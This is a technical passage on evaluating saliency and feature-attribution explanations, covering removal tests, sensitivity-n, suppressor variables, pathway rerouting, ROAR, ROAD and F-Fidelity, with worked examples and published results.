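The selectivity test uses an explanation's scores only to rank the features, as the four-feature example showed. A good result therefore does not justify reading the colours of a heatmap as proportions and concluding that one patch accounts for most of the prediction.

Some explanation methods guarantee that their scores add up to the right total. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness and point out that it is a theorem about a method, not a finding about a dataset. But completeness constrains only the total. For the model $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, with all inputs at 1, the scores 8, 0, 0 and 0 add up to the right total but are wrong for every feature.

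Sensitivity-n, a criterion from Ancona and colleagues, does use the sizes. An explanation satisfies it for a given $n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the fall in the output when the tester removes the whole set:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \qquad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

Completeness is the case in which $S$ contains all the features. Since an image has too many sets to check, the tester draws random sets of $n$ features and calculates the correlation between the summed scores and the falls. The tester then repeats this for other values of $n$.

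Over all pairs of features in the four-feature model, the correct scores 5, 3, 1 and −1 have a correlation of 1. The scores 100, 3, 1 and −1, which get a perfect result on the selectivity test, have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation still misses some errors. It doesn't change if every score doubles. Nor does it change if every score rises by 10, because all the sets have the same number of features.

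Sensitivity-n works poorly when features interact. In the product model, removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone lowers the score by 1, so $n = 1$ requires the scores 1, 1 and 0. Removing any two of the three inputs also lowers the score by 1, so $n = 2$ requires a score of 0.5 for each input, including the irrelevant one. No explanation can satisfy both requirements, so a poor result may come from interactions in the model rather than a mistake in the explanation. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, object to such criteria because they essentially assume a linear relationship between the scores and the change in the output, and instead use only tests of the order of the scores.

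### A lower score and the same decision

A feature can raise the scores of several classes at once. Suppose class A's score is $5x_1 + 3x_2$ and class B's is $5x_1 + 1$, with both inputs at 1. A leads 8 to 6. Removing $x_1$ lowers A's score to 3, but A still leads 3 to 1. Removing $x_2$ lowers A's score only to 5, but B now leads 6 to 5. A test that measures the drop in A's raw score therefore gives a better result to an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first, although only $x_2$ affects the choice between the classes.

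In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) altered a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that the top left pixel made the largest contribution to the score of every class. All the scores rose by the same amount, so the accuracy stayed at 79.51%. Cancelling that pixel's contribution would lower the class score more than cancelling any other pixel's, but it would not change any of the classifier's decisions. Wang and Wang used this model to criticise a different metric.

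Wang and Wang argue that testers should track the class score rather than accuracy, because an attribution for one class contains no information about the other classes. This is right when the attribution explains a single class score. But a user who asks why the model chose class A over class B needs an explanation of the difference between the two scores, so the test should track that difference.

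A slow fall does not prove that an explanation is wrong. In the two-feature model used earlier, $2x_1 + 3x_2$ at $x = (1,\ 0.5)$, the gradient ranks $x_2$ first and so does worse on the test when removed inputs are replaced with zero. But it correctly measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, which the test does not measure.

Wang and Wang conclude that pixel-flipping is appropriate only for explanations that represent additive contributions. That seems too strict, because a gradient's low score is still useful to someone who would otherwise read the gradient as a list of contributions.

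### What the model uses and what indicates the class

A model can rely on a feature that has no relationship with the class. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease that raises a marker in the body. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. In its simplest form, their model of the data is

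$$x_1 = s + r, \qquad x_2 = r, \qquad y = s$$

where $s$ is the disease signal, $r$ is the normal level for the patient's sex, $x_1$ is the measured marker and $y$ is what the classifier should predict. Knowing $x_2$ alone does not help to predict $y$. But $x_1$ alone is an imprecise guide, because it mixes the signal with the normal level. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the normal level and predicts $y$ perfectly. A feature like $x_2$, which has no association with the target but helps the model to cancel noise in another feature, is a suppressor variable.

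Suppose the normal level for a patient's sex is 2 below the average, and the patient's marker is 1 below. Then $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = -2$ and the output is 1. If the tester removes a feature by setting it to the average, 0, then removing $x_2$ lowers the output to −1, and removing $x_1$ raises it to 2.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1 and 2 removals | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
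| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1, 2, 0 | 1 |

The explanation that ranks sex first scores better on the selectivity test. That ranking describes the model correctly, because the model would have classified this marker as low without the patient's sex as an input. But a doctor who concluded that sex affects the risk of the disease would be wrong. Wilming and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which a doctor who knows that the feature is unrelated to the disease decides that the model is untrustworthy.

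Wilming and colleagues tested how explanation methods treat suppressors, using 100 synthetic datasets of 8 by 8 images. The class signal was in the two left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class was in the two upper corners. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a linear classifier could use it to cancel the distraction in the upper left. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically associated with the class, and measured how well each explanation separated important pixels from the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

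Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values stayed around 0.6. LRP and Shapley values did moderately well. The best methods, which accounted for how the features vary together in the training data, came close to 1.

Wilming and colleagues extend their criticism to tests that manipulate features. In real data, the marker and the patient's sex are correlated, so changing one without the other creates cases that don't follow the distribution of the data. They argue that such cases reveal little about how the model behaves in its intended use. But they accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help debug it.

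The disagreement is about what "important" should mean. An auditor wants to know that a model uses the patient's sex, and an explanation that left this out would be unfaithful, but a researcher studying the disease needs the stricter definition.

The stricter definition can count inputs as unimportant when they matter only in combination. For example, if the class depends on whether two inputs differ, neither input may be associated with the class by itself. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in image classification the information may lie in such dependencies between features. Their experiments used only linear data, and they do not claim to know how much suppressors matter in practice.

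### Explanations trained on the test

If researchers accept the area under the curve as a measure of faithfulness, they could search directly for the ranking with the best area. Møller and colleagues do this with a method called Ra-NEM. They leave the classifier as it is and train a second network to produce heatmaps for it. For each training image, they:

1. draw a random number $k$;
2. keep the $k$ pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and replace the rest with zeros, random noise or a blurred copy of the image;
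3. adjust the second network so that the classifier gives its original prediction a higher probability.

Because $k$ is random, the average over many draws approximates the area under the insertion curve. Sorting pixels and cutting off the list at rank $k$ gives no usable gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores and computes gradients with a smooth approximation of the cut.

Møller and colleagues trained the second network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The comparison included eight other methods.

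| Network | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 | Integrated gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 | RISE, 0.532 |

Ra-NEM trains a second network, as the earlier method NEMt does. It came first on three networks and fifth on VGG-16, but Møller and colleagues do not report its lead over the runner-up as highly significant on ResNet-50 or the vision transformer. Ra-NEM's main practical advantage is speed, since it makes a heatmap in about 0.004 seconds and RISE takes about 13 seconds.

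They defend training on the measure as a principled way to get good explanations, if one accepts that the measure captures faithfulness. They also tried to avoid fitting one version of the test by training with three kinds of replacement and a random number of pixels.

Some other results for Ra-NEM don't depend on the training objective. Randomising the classifier's weights produced heatmaps that had almost no rank correlation with the originals (0.051), so Ra-NEM does not simply outline objects regardless of the classifier. Its heatmaps also changed less on average than those of any other method tested after slight changes to the input.

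On ResNet-50, the classifier changed its prediction after 16.8% of the image had been removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. This result is less independent because it comes from another removal test, and the test replaced the removed parts with zeros, which Ra-NEM had also used in training.

### A mismatch in the definition of deletion

Møller and colleagues describe deletion as removing features in order of decreasing relevance, which is the usual definition. But their formula keeps the top $d - i$ of the $d$ features at step $i$, so it removes the lowest-ranked features first. It then records one minus the output. From this formula they derive

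$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}$$

when both curves use the same replacement. Apart from a small difference at the ends of the curves, this is the known equality between insertion and least-relevant-first removal. It doesn't apply to the selectivity test. In the product model, the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 have different insertion areas, 0.5 and 0.25, but the same most-relevant-first area.

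Under the usual definition of deletion, the insertion and deletion curves are not equivalent, although Møller and colleagues write that they are and that their argument for insertion therefore also holds for deletion. The difference affects what Ra-NEM learns. In the maximum model, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 have the same insertion area, so training on insertion gives the network no reason to rank the redundant $x_2$ above the irrelevant $x_3$. Møller and colleagues do not specify which order they used for deletion in their experiments, so it is unclear whether the scores in the table would reveal this kind of mistake.

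### High scores by another route

Searching for the best insertion area can also favour a feature that the model did not need for its prediction. Consider

$$f(x) = \max(x_1 x_2,\ 0.6\,x_3)$$

with all inputs at 1. The output of 1 comes from $x_1$ and $x_2$, and removing $x_3$ changes nothing. But when the tester starts with an empty input, $x_3$ alone raises the output to 0.6, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no effect until both are present. Restoring $x_3$ first gives the curve 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1, with a mean of 0.55. Restoring $x_1$ and $x_2$ first gives 0, 0, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.50.

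The ranking with $x_3$ at the top therefore does better on this test, and also on the symmetric relevance gain, where it scores 0.05 against −0.05. Shapley values also put $x_3$ first, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the other inputs. So the ranking isn't simply an error, because $x_3$ contributes the most to the output when other inputs are missing, even though it didn't produce the output when all the inputs were present.

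In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) looked for this problem in real networks and called it pathway rerouting. A network given a partial image can recover its original prediction through internal features that did not support that prediction for the intact image. The insertion score is then high even though the network computes its output differently.

To provoke the problem, they optimised the insertion curve separately for each photograph. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five masks that replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, adjusting them all to raise the class score. The masks are nested, so any part of the image that one mask keeps is also kept by the masks that replace less. The heatmap is the average of the five masks.

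They then checked whether the network still relied on the same internal features. A late layer of an image network has hundreds or thousands of channels, each of which responds to some pattern. For each intact photograph, Zhang and McMillan switched off one channel after another, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They kept these channels switched off while they ran the insertion test again, and calculated

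$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area with the channels off}}{\text{insertion area with all channels on}}$$

If the partial images depend on the same channels as the intact photograph, $\rho$ should be low. The table gives the results for each network on 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 $\rho$ | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 $\rho$ |
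|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 |

EQO had by far the best insertion scores. Switching off the channels behind the original prediction left it with about 80% of its score, and the other methods with less than half of theirs. On VGG-16, switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score, so the result depends on which channels are switched off.

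In a second check, Zhang and McMillan used EQO on an entirely black image to find a mask that would make the network predict a chosen class. They repeated this for 999 classes, and EQO succeeded for 97.1% of them on ResNet-50 and 94.7% on VGG-16. This was possible because removed pixels were replaced with the average colour instead of black, so the shape of the mask created a two-colour pattern that the network classified as the chosen class.

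The change in $\rho$ is large, but part of it may come from saturation, because EQO pushes the class score as high as it can. Computing $\rho$ from log-odds would show how much. Zhang and McMillan also note that switching off channels can itself put the network in an unnatural state, and that no particular value of $\rho$ marks the point at which an explanation becomes unfaithful. On a vision transformer, where they removed image patches instead of channels, the check did not distinguish EQO (0.453) from two established methods (0.467 and 0.462), but the black-image check did, with a success rate of 99.5%.

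They also propose a remedy, ClipGrad, which blocks changes during the mask search that would push the network's internal activations away from their values for the intact image. The less strict of its two main variants kept part of EQO's lead, with an insertion area of 0.566 on VGG-16, and lowered $\rho$ to 0.423. Its deletion area fell to 0.081, better than Grad-CAM's or RISE's. On the black image, it reached the chosen class only 0.1% of the time.

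The deletion scores would have revealed a problem even without access to the network's internals. EQO's deletion area was the worst, or tied for worst, in all four combinations of network and dataset tested. Zhang and McMillan produced the exploit only for insertion and only with simple replacements, and they suggest that more realistic replacements may limit it.

### Whether Ra-NEM reroutes too

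Ra-NEM and EQO pursue nearly the same objective, but Ra-NEM has less freedom to exploit a particular photograph. It learns one set of rules from thousands of images and never uses the classifier's response to its heatmap for a new image. Møller and colleagues think this is the main reason it doesn't always score best. Changing the prediction also required removing less of the image with Ra-NEM than with RISE, while EQO did badly when the tester removed its top pixels.

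These differences make severe rerouting less likely, but they don't rule it out. Passing the weight-randomisation check isn't evidence against rerouting, because a heatmap that exploits a network's alternative routes also depends on its weights. A more direct check would be to measure $\rho$ for Ra-NEM, or to try to train it to produce chosen classes from a black image.

The general objection to methods like these is circularity. If a method optimises a measure, a high score on that measure shows that the optimisation worked, but is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. Møller and colleagues answered part of this objection by testing on new images, which showed that the method had learned something that generalises, but not that the measure was the right one to optimise. Evidence for that has to come from outside the objective. For a method trained on insertion,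 removing the most relevant inputs first, with an unfamiliar replacement, is a useful start.

### Whether occlusion has a built-in advantage

A milder circularity affects methods that were not trained on the test. Wang and Wang observe that many researchers introduced their metrics as by-products of new explanation methods, to show those methods' advantages. The papers that introduced LRP and RISE both included a test of this kind. RISE and occlusion also resemble the test because they too cover parts of the image.

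When occlusion uses the same patches and replacement as the test, its advantage is guaranteed only at the first step. From the second step on, the test removes features from an input that has already lost some, while occlusion only measures removals from the complete input. This makes no difference in an additive model, but with redundant features occlusion can fail completely. In the maximum model, removing any single input leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives all three inputs a score of zero. If the tester breaks the tie at random, the average most-relevant-first area is 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the correct ranking.

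The published comparisons don't show a general advantage either. Møller and colleagues found that RISE did much better than integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. They suggest that RISE's smooth heatmaps suit some convolutional networks but not networks that divide the image into patches. Zhang and McMillan found that RISE had lower insertion scores than Grad-CAM on both networks and both datasets they tested. Integrated gradients, which doesn't cover any of the input, had a lower deletion area than RISE in all four cases, and the lowest insertion area of any method.

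These comparisons can't show how large any such advantage is, because the methods differ in many other ways. A better experiment would keep the method the same and change only whether its replacement for removed inputs matches the test's. Blücher and colleagues did this for Shapley values and found that matching usually helped.

One reply to the objection is that the match is legitimate. If a user wants to know what happens when parts of the image disappear, a method that measures this directly should do well. The reply works for that user, but it doesn't make the test a fair comparison between occlusion and a method that measures something else, such as the gradient. It also applies only to the kind of removal the user cares about. If occlusion scores best only when the test uses the same grey squares and patch size that occlusion uses, the result holds only for grey squares of that size.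 A tester can check this by repeating the comparison with a replacement and a patch size that none of the methods used to produce their heatmaps.

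## Separating lost information from unfamiliar input

A removal curve can fall because the classifier has lost the evidence for its decision, or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. The curve alone can't show which. Montavon and colleagues advised testers to keep altered images close to the training data, and R-OMS helps testers choose a replacement that the network can handle, but neither shows how much of a particular fall came from lost evidence.

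Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New networks trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53% on the damaged test images. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

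### Scattered pixels and solid holes

Wang and Wang's results suggest that unfamiliar input affects some explanations more than others, which makes the problem more serious. They removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in Grad-CAM's order and in random order, and measured the fall in VGG-16's class score. At first, the score fell faster with random removal, but the difference shrank as more pixels were removed. Taken at face value, this would make the random ranking a better explanation than Grad-CAM's.

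They also compared six explanation methods. The best three were gradient saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that blocks negative values on their way back through the network. All three tend to mark isolated pixels, as a random order does, so removing the marked pixels covers the photograph in specks. The other methods mark adjacent pixels, and removing those cuts a hole in the photograph.

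Wang and Wang then tried to separate the effect of the removed pixels' location from that of their arrangement. They took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000 out of 50,176, and removed $n$ of these at random. On average, a fraction $n/N$ of the removed pixels are also in Grad-CAM's top $n$, which is half of them when $n = 7{,}500$ and $N = 15{,}000$. Removing pixels this way lowered the score more than removing them in Grad-CAM's order or completely at random, and the difference from Grad-CAM's order was greatest when $n$ was about half of $N$.

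A scrambled copy of Grad-CAM's ranking thus scored better than the original, which suggests that the specks themselves cause much of the fall in confidence. The experiment doesn't fully isolate their effect, because scattered removal also damages the whole object at once, while Grad-CAM's order starts with one part of it. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change the arrangement without also changing something else.

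### Outputs that training does not determine

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual objection incomplete. They argue that, for a particular trained model, the output clearly fell because the tester replaced some features. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

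Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On an unfamiliar input, the model's output also depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of the weights. Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. If the tester replaces the word with a mask token that never occurred in training, every altered input is the same, and the model never learned from the data how to classify it. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give a word a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first model happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

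*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* considers inputs that have $D$ dimensions, where realistic inputs lie on a surface with only $d$ dimensions. It proves that, for any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier produces the same outputs on that surface but has a gradient explanation close to the target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$. The data constrain how the output changes along the surface, but not how it changes when the input leaves it.

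The paper illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

$$f = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$$

The bank can disguise the role of gender by adding taxes as a feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, then $400\,x_{\text{income}} - 1000\,x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every applicant, and adding it changes no decision:

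$$\tilde f = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 400.1\,x_{\text{income}} - 1000\,x_{\text{taxes}}$$

The same trick works against the selectivity test. For example, a man might have an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, and the test might remove features by setting them to zero.

| Removed | Score in $f$ | Score in $\tilde f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gender | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income | 0.9 | −399.1 |
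| Taxes | 1.0 | 401.0 |
| Income and taxes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the disguised model, the test favours an explanation that ranks income first, even though the model classifies every real applicant exactly as before. Removing income but keeping taxes creates an impossible applicant. Removing both together avoids this, and gender again appears to matter most.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. A network that nobody designed to deceive may behave much more sensibly on inputs unlike its training data. Good accuracy on ordinary test images isn't evidence of this, though, because the two loan models have the same accuracy.

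### ROAR: retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a network and produce a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
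4. Repeat this for other percentages and other explanation methods.

The better explanation method is the one whose removals lower the new networks' accuracy more. Because the score comes from a whole dataset, it can't evaluate the explanation of a single prediction.

The test used ResNet-50 on photographs from ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order and no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Averaging heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the heatmaps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring a single heatmap gave only a slight advantage over random.

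ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. Some of the datasets were for a reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and hardly separated the methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to test eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, which took 120 training runs. That was too many to do on ImageNet, so the experiment used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

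### What a retrained network can show

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests new networks instead of the one the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

For the classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow, a correct heatmap marks the snow. ROAR removes the snow from every photograph and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy may therefore hardly fall, in which case the correct heatmap gets a poor score.

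Hooker and colleagues recognise that the new network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may contain the same information. They therefore recommend testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant copies are gone.

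On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't fall for integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values) until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Either these methods rank pixels badly or small photographs contain a lot of redundancy, and ROAR alone can't distinguish between the two. A fall in accuracy is better evidence, but it shows only that the removed pixels help to predict the class. The original network may have used other information to predict it.

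The same problem affects the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR. It has 16 features, of which four contain information about the class:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $z$ determines the class, $\eta$ is a large disturbance that affects all the features, and $\epsilon$ is small independent noise. The list $a$ is zero except for the four informative features, and $d$ sets how strongly the disturbance affects each feature. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Removing features in this order quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining the accuracy stayed the same until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

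A linear model trained on these data generally uses the uninformative features to cancel the disturbance. They act as suppressor variables, like the patient's sex in the medical example. Removing them therefore disrupts the original model, while a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst ranking, but the example instead shows that ROAR finds features that carry information about the class, which are not necessarily the features the original model relies on.

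### ROAD: class information in the shape of the holes

Retraining creates a further problem because the network can learn to recognise the class from the holes left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct heatmap marks the object, so ROAR covers the object with a plain patch. The retrained network can then read the class from the patch's position and be right every time, which makes the correct heatmap look useless.

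The paper uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, to describe this leak. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left-hand side is the class information available to the new network. The tester wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the class information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask, and the third reduces this leak when the altered image hides the mask. If all the holes have the same recognisable colour, the image fully reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-or-right example with two equally common classes, the equation reads 1 = 0 + 1 − 0 bits, so all the information comes from the mask.

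The leak was large on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. With the complete images, accuracy was about 85%.

To hide the mask, the paper proposes noisy linear imputation, which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the weights add up to one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

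The researchers tested this fill with eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Plain colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
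| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining changed the rankings so little that the paper recommends omitting it. The resulting test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), examines the original network and took 33 seconds to evaluate integrated gradients, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The paper suggests that leakage may cause much of the disagreement between the two removal orders. This makes sense with retraining, because a leak keeps accuracy high, which counts against an explanation when the most relevant inputs are removed first and in its favour when the least relevant are removed first. Of four versions of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked last when the most relevant inputs were removed first and came top when the least relevant were. With the noisy linear fill, it came top in both orders.

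But when the network isn't retrained, leakage can't easily explain the lack of agreement, because the network has had no chance to learn what the holes mean. Unfamiliar input is a more likely cause. Agreement between the orders also doesn't prove that a ranking is correct. The product and maximum models show that the two orders can disagree for good reasons, and the paper acknowledges that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

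### A preference for compact regions

The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters after retraining, but in the opposite direction. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two controls on a collection of bird photographs, neither of which uses any information about the network. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, where lower counts as better.

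| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| Random rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

A network can learn to work around scattered gaps because nearby pixels contain much the same information, but it can't recover a bird's head from the edges of a large hole. Plain removal without retraining tends to favour scattered heatmaps, as Wang and Wang found, while ROAR favours compact ones.

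Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps before running the test. In a version presented at a workshop in 2026, they report 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine heatmaps and controls, and three removal levels. Blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Another filter, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. ROAD's fill doesn't remove the advantage of filtered heatmaps, probably because it restores isolated pixels well and large holes badly.

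Blurring can't add information about the network, since the filter's only input is the heatmap. A better score after blurring therefore doesn't prove that the heatmap contains more of that information. But the blurred heatmap may still be a better ranking, because gradient heatmaps are noisy and averaging neighbouring values can reveal a pattern that the noise obscured. The comparison of random pixels with random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because neither contains a pattern for blurring to reveal.

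The bias casts doubt on ROAR's original ranking of methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. These two methods may have ranked highest partly because of the shape of their masks. But removing whole objects could also be a sign of a good explanation, so the ranking isn't necessarily wrong. Similarly, in the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing the heatmaps of InputIBA, the paper's own method, was enough to bring it level with Grad-CAM, which had been slightly ahead.

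Song and colleagues recommend reporting the masks' total variation alongside the score. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so compact masks have low values. In their experiments, it accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the removal level.

### Training on inputs with random gaps

Another remedy is to train the network on inputs with random parts missing. The network then becomes familiar with gaps, but their shapes contain no information about the class because they are placed at random rather than according to an explanation. Researchers can also use one network to test all the methods.

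Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers. They added a copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Explanations often scored worse on networks trained with gaps in their input than on ordinary networks. A good explanation should select words that keep the model's confidence close to its original level when only those words remain. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the confidence of ordinary networks fell by 11.9 points with a method called Anchors and by 20.0 with LIME. On the networks trained with gaps, it fell by 31.0 and 27.1, so LIME did better than Anchors. Hase and colleagues attribute the better scores on ordinary networks to unfamiliar inputs, which make it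 easier to find words that push the confidence towards 0 or 1.

The networks trained with gaps are different models, however, and may rely on different words, so the change in ranking doesn't prove that the first ranking was wrong about the ordinary networks. Hase and colleagues avoid this difficulty by recommending that people use the network trained with gaps for the task itself. The test and the explanation then concern the model that makes the decisions. This isn't possible for someone auditing a model they can't replace.

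Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt an existing network instead. They continue its training on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the elements missing at random, and use the resulting copy only for the evaluation. The tester then limits the removals to the amount that the copy has learned to handle:

1. Take the $s$ elements that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Remove a random sample of them, with at most $\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$ elements, where $n$ is the size of the input and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the selected elements that the tester would like to remove.
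3. Repeat the sampling, and subtract the average accuracy from the accuracy on intact inputs.

For a photograph of 50,176 pixels and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 5,017 pixels. If the explanation selects 10,035 pixels and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the tester would remove 8,028 pixels without the limit but removes only 5,017 with it, or half of the selected region. The tester also removes a sample of the remaining pixels. A good explanation produces a large fall in confidence when the selected pixels are removed and a small fall when the others are.

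Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on explanations that they had made progressively worse with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. The plain version, which removes all the selected elements from the original input and keeps the original network, sometimes scored completely random explanations higher than ones that matched the known answer.

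The limit controls how many pixels the tester removes but not how they are arranged. If the training gaps are scattered across the image, removing a sample from one compact region may still produce an image unfamiliar to the classifier, especially if $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the sample fills the region. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this less likely but leaves more of the evidence in place. Random sampling also ignores how pixels rank within the selected region, so the tester has to repeat the evaluation with several values of $s$ to test a ranking.

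### Discounting unfamiliar images

A tester can also reduce the influence of the least familiar images without changing the network. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) multiply the class probability by a familiarity score, which they compute by comparing the network's internal features for an altered image with its learned pattern for each class. The score is 1 if the altered image's closest match is at least as good as the intact image's, and 0 if it is no better than a completely grey image's.

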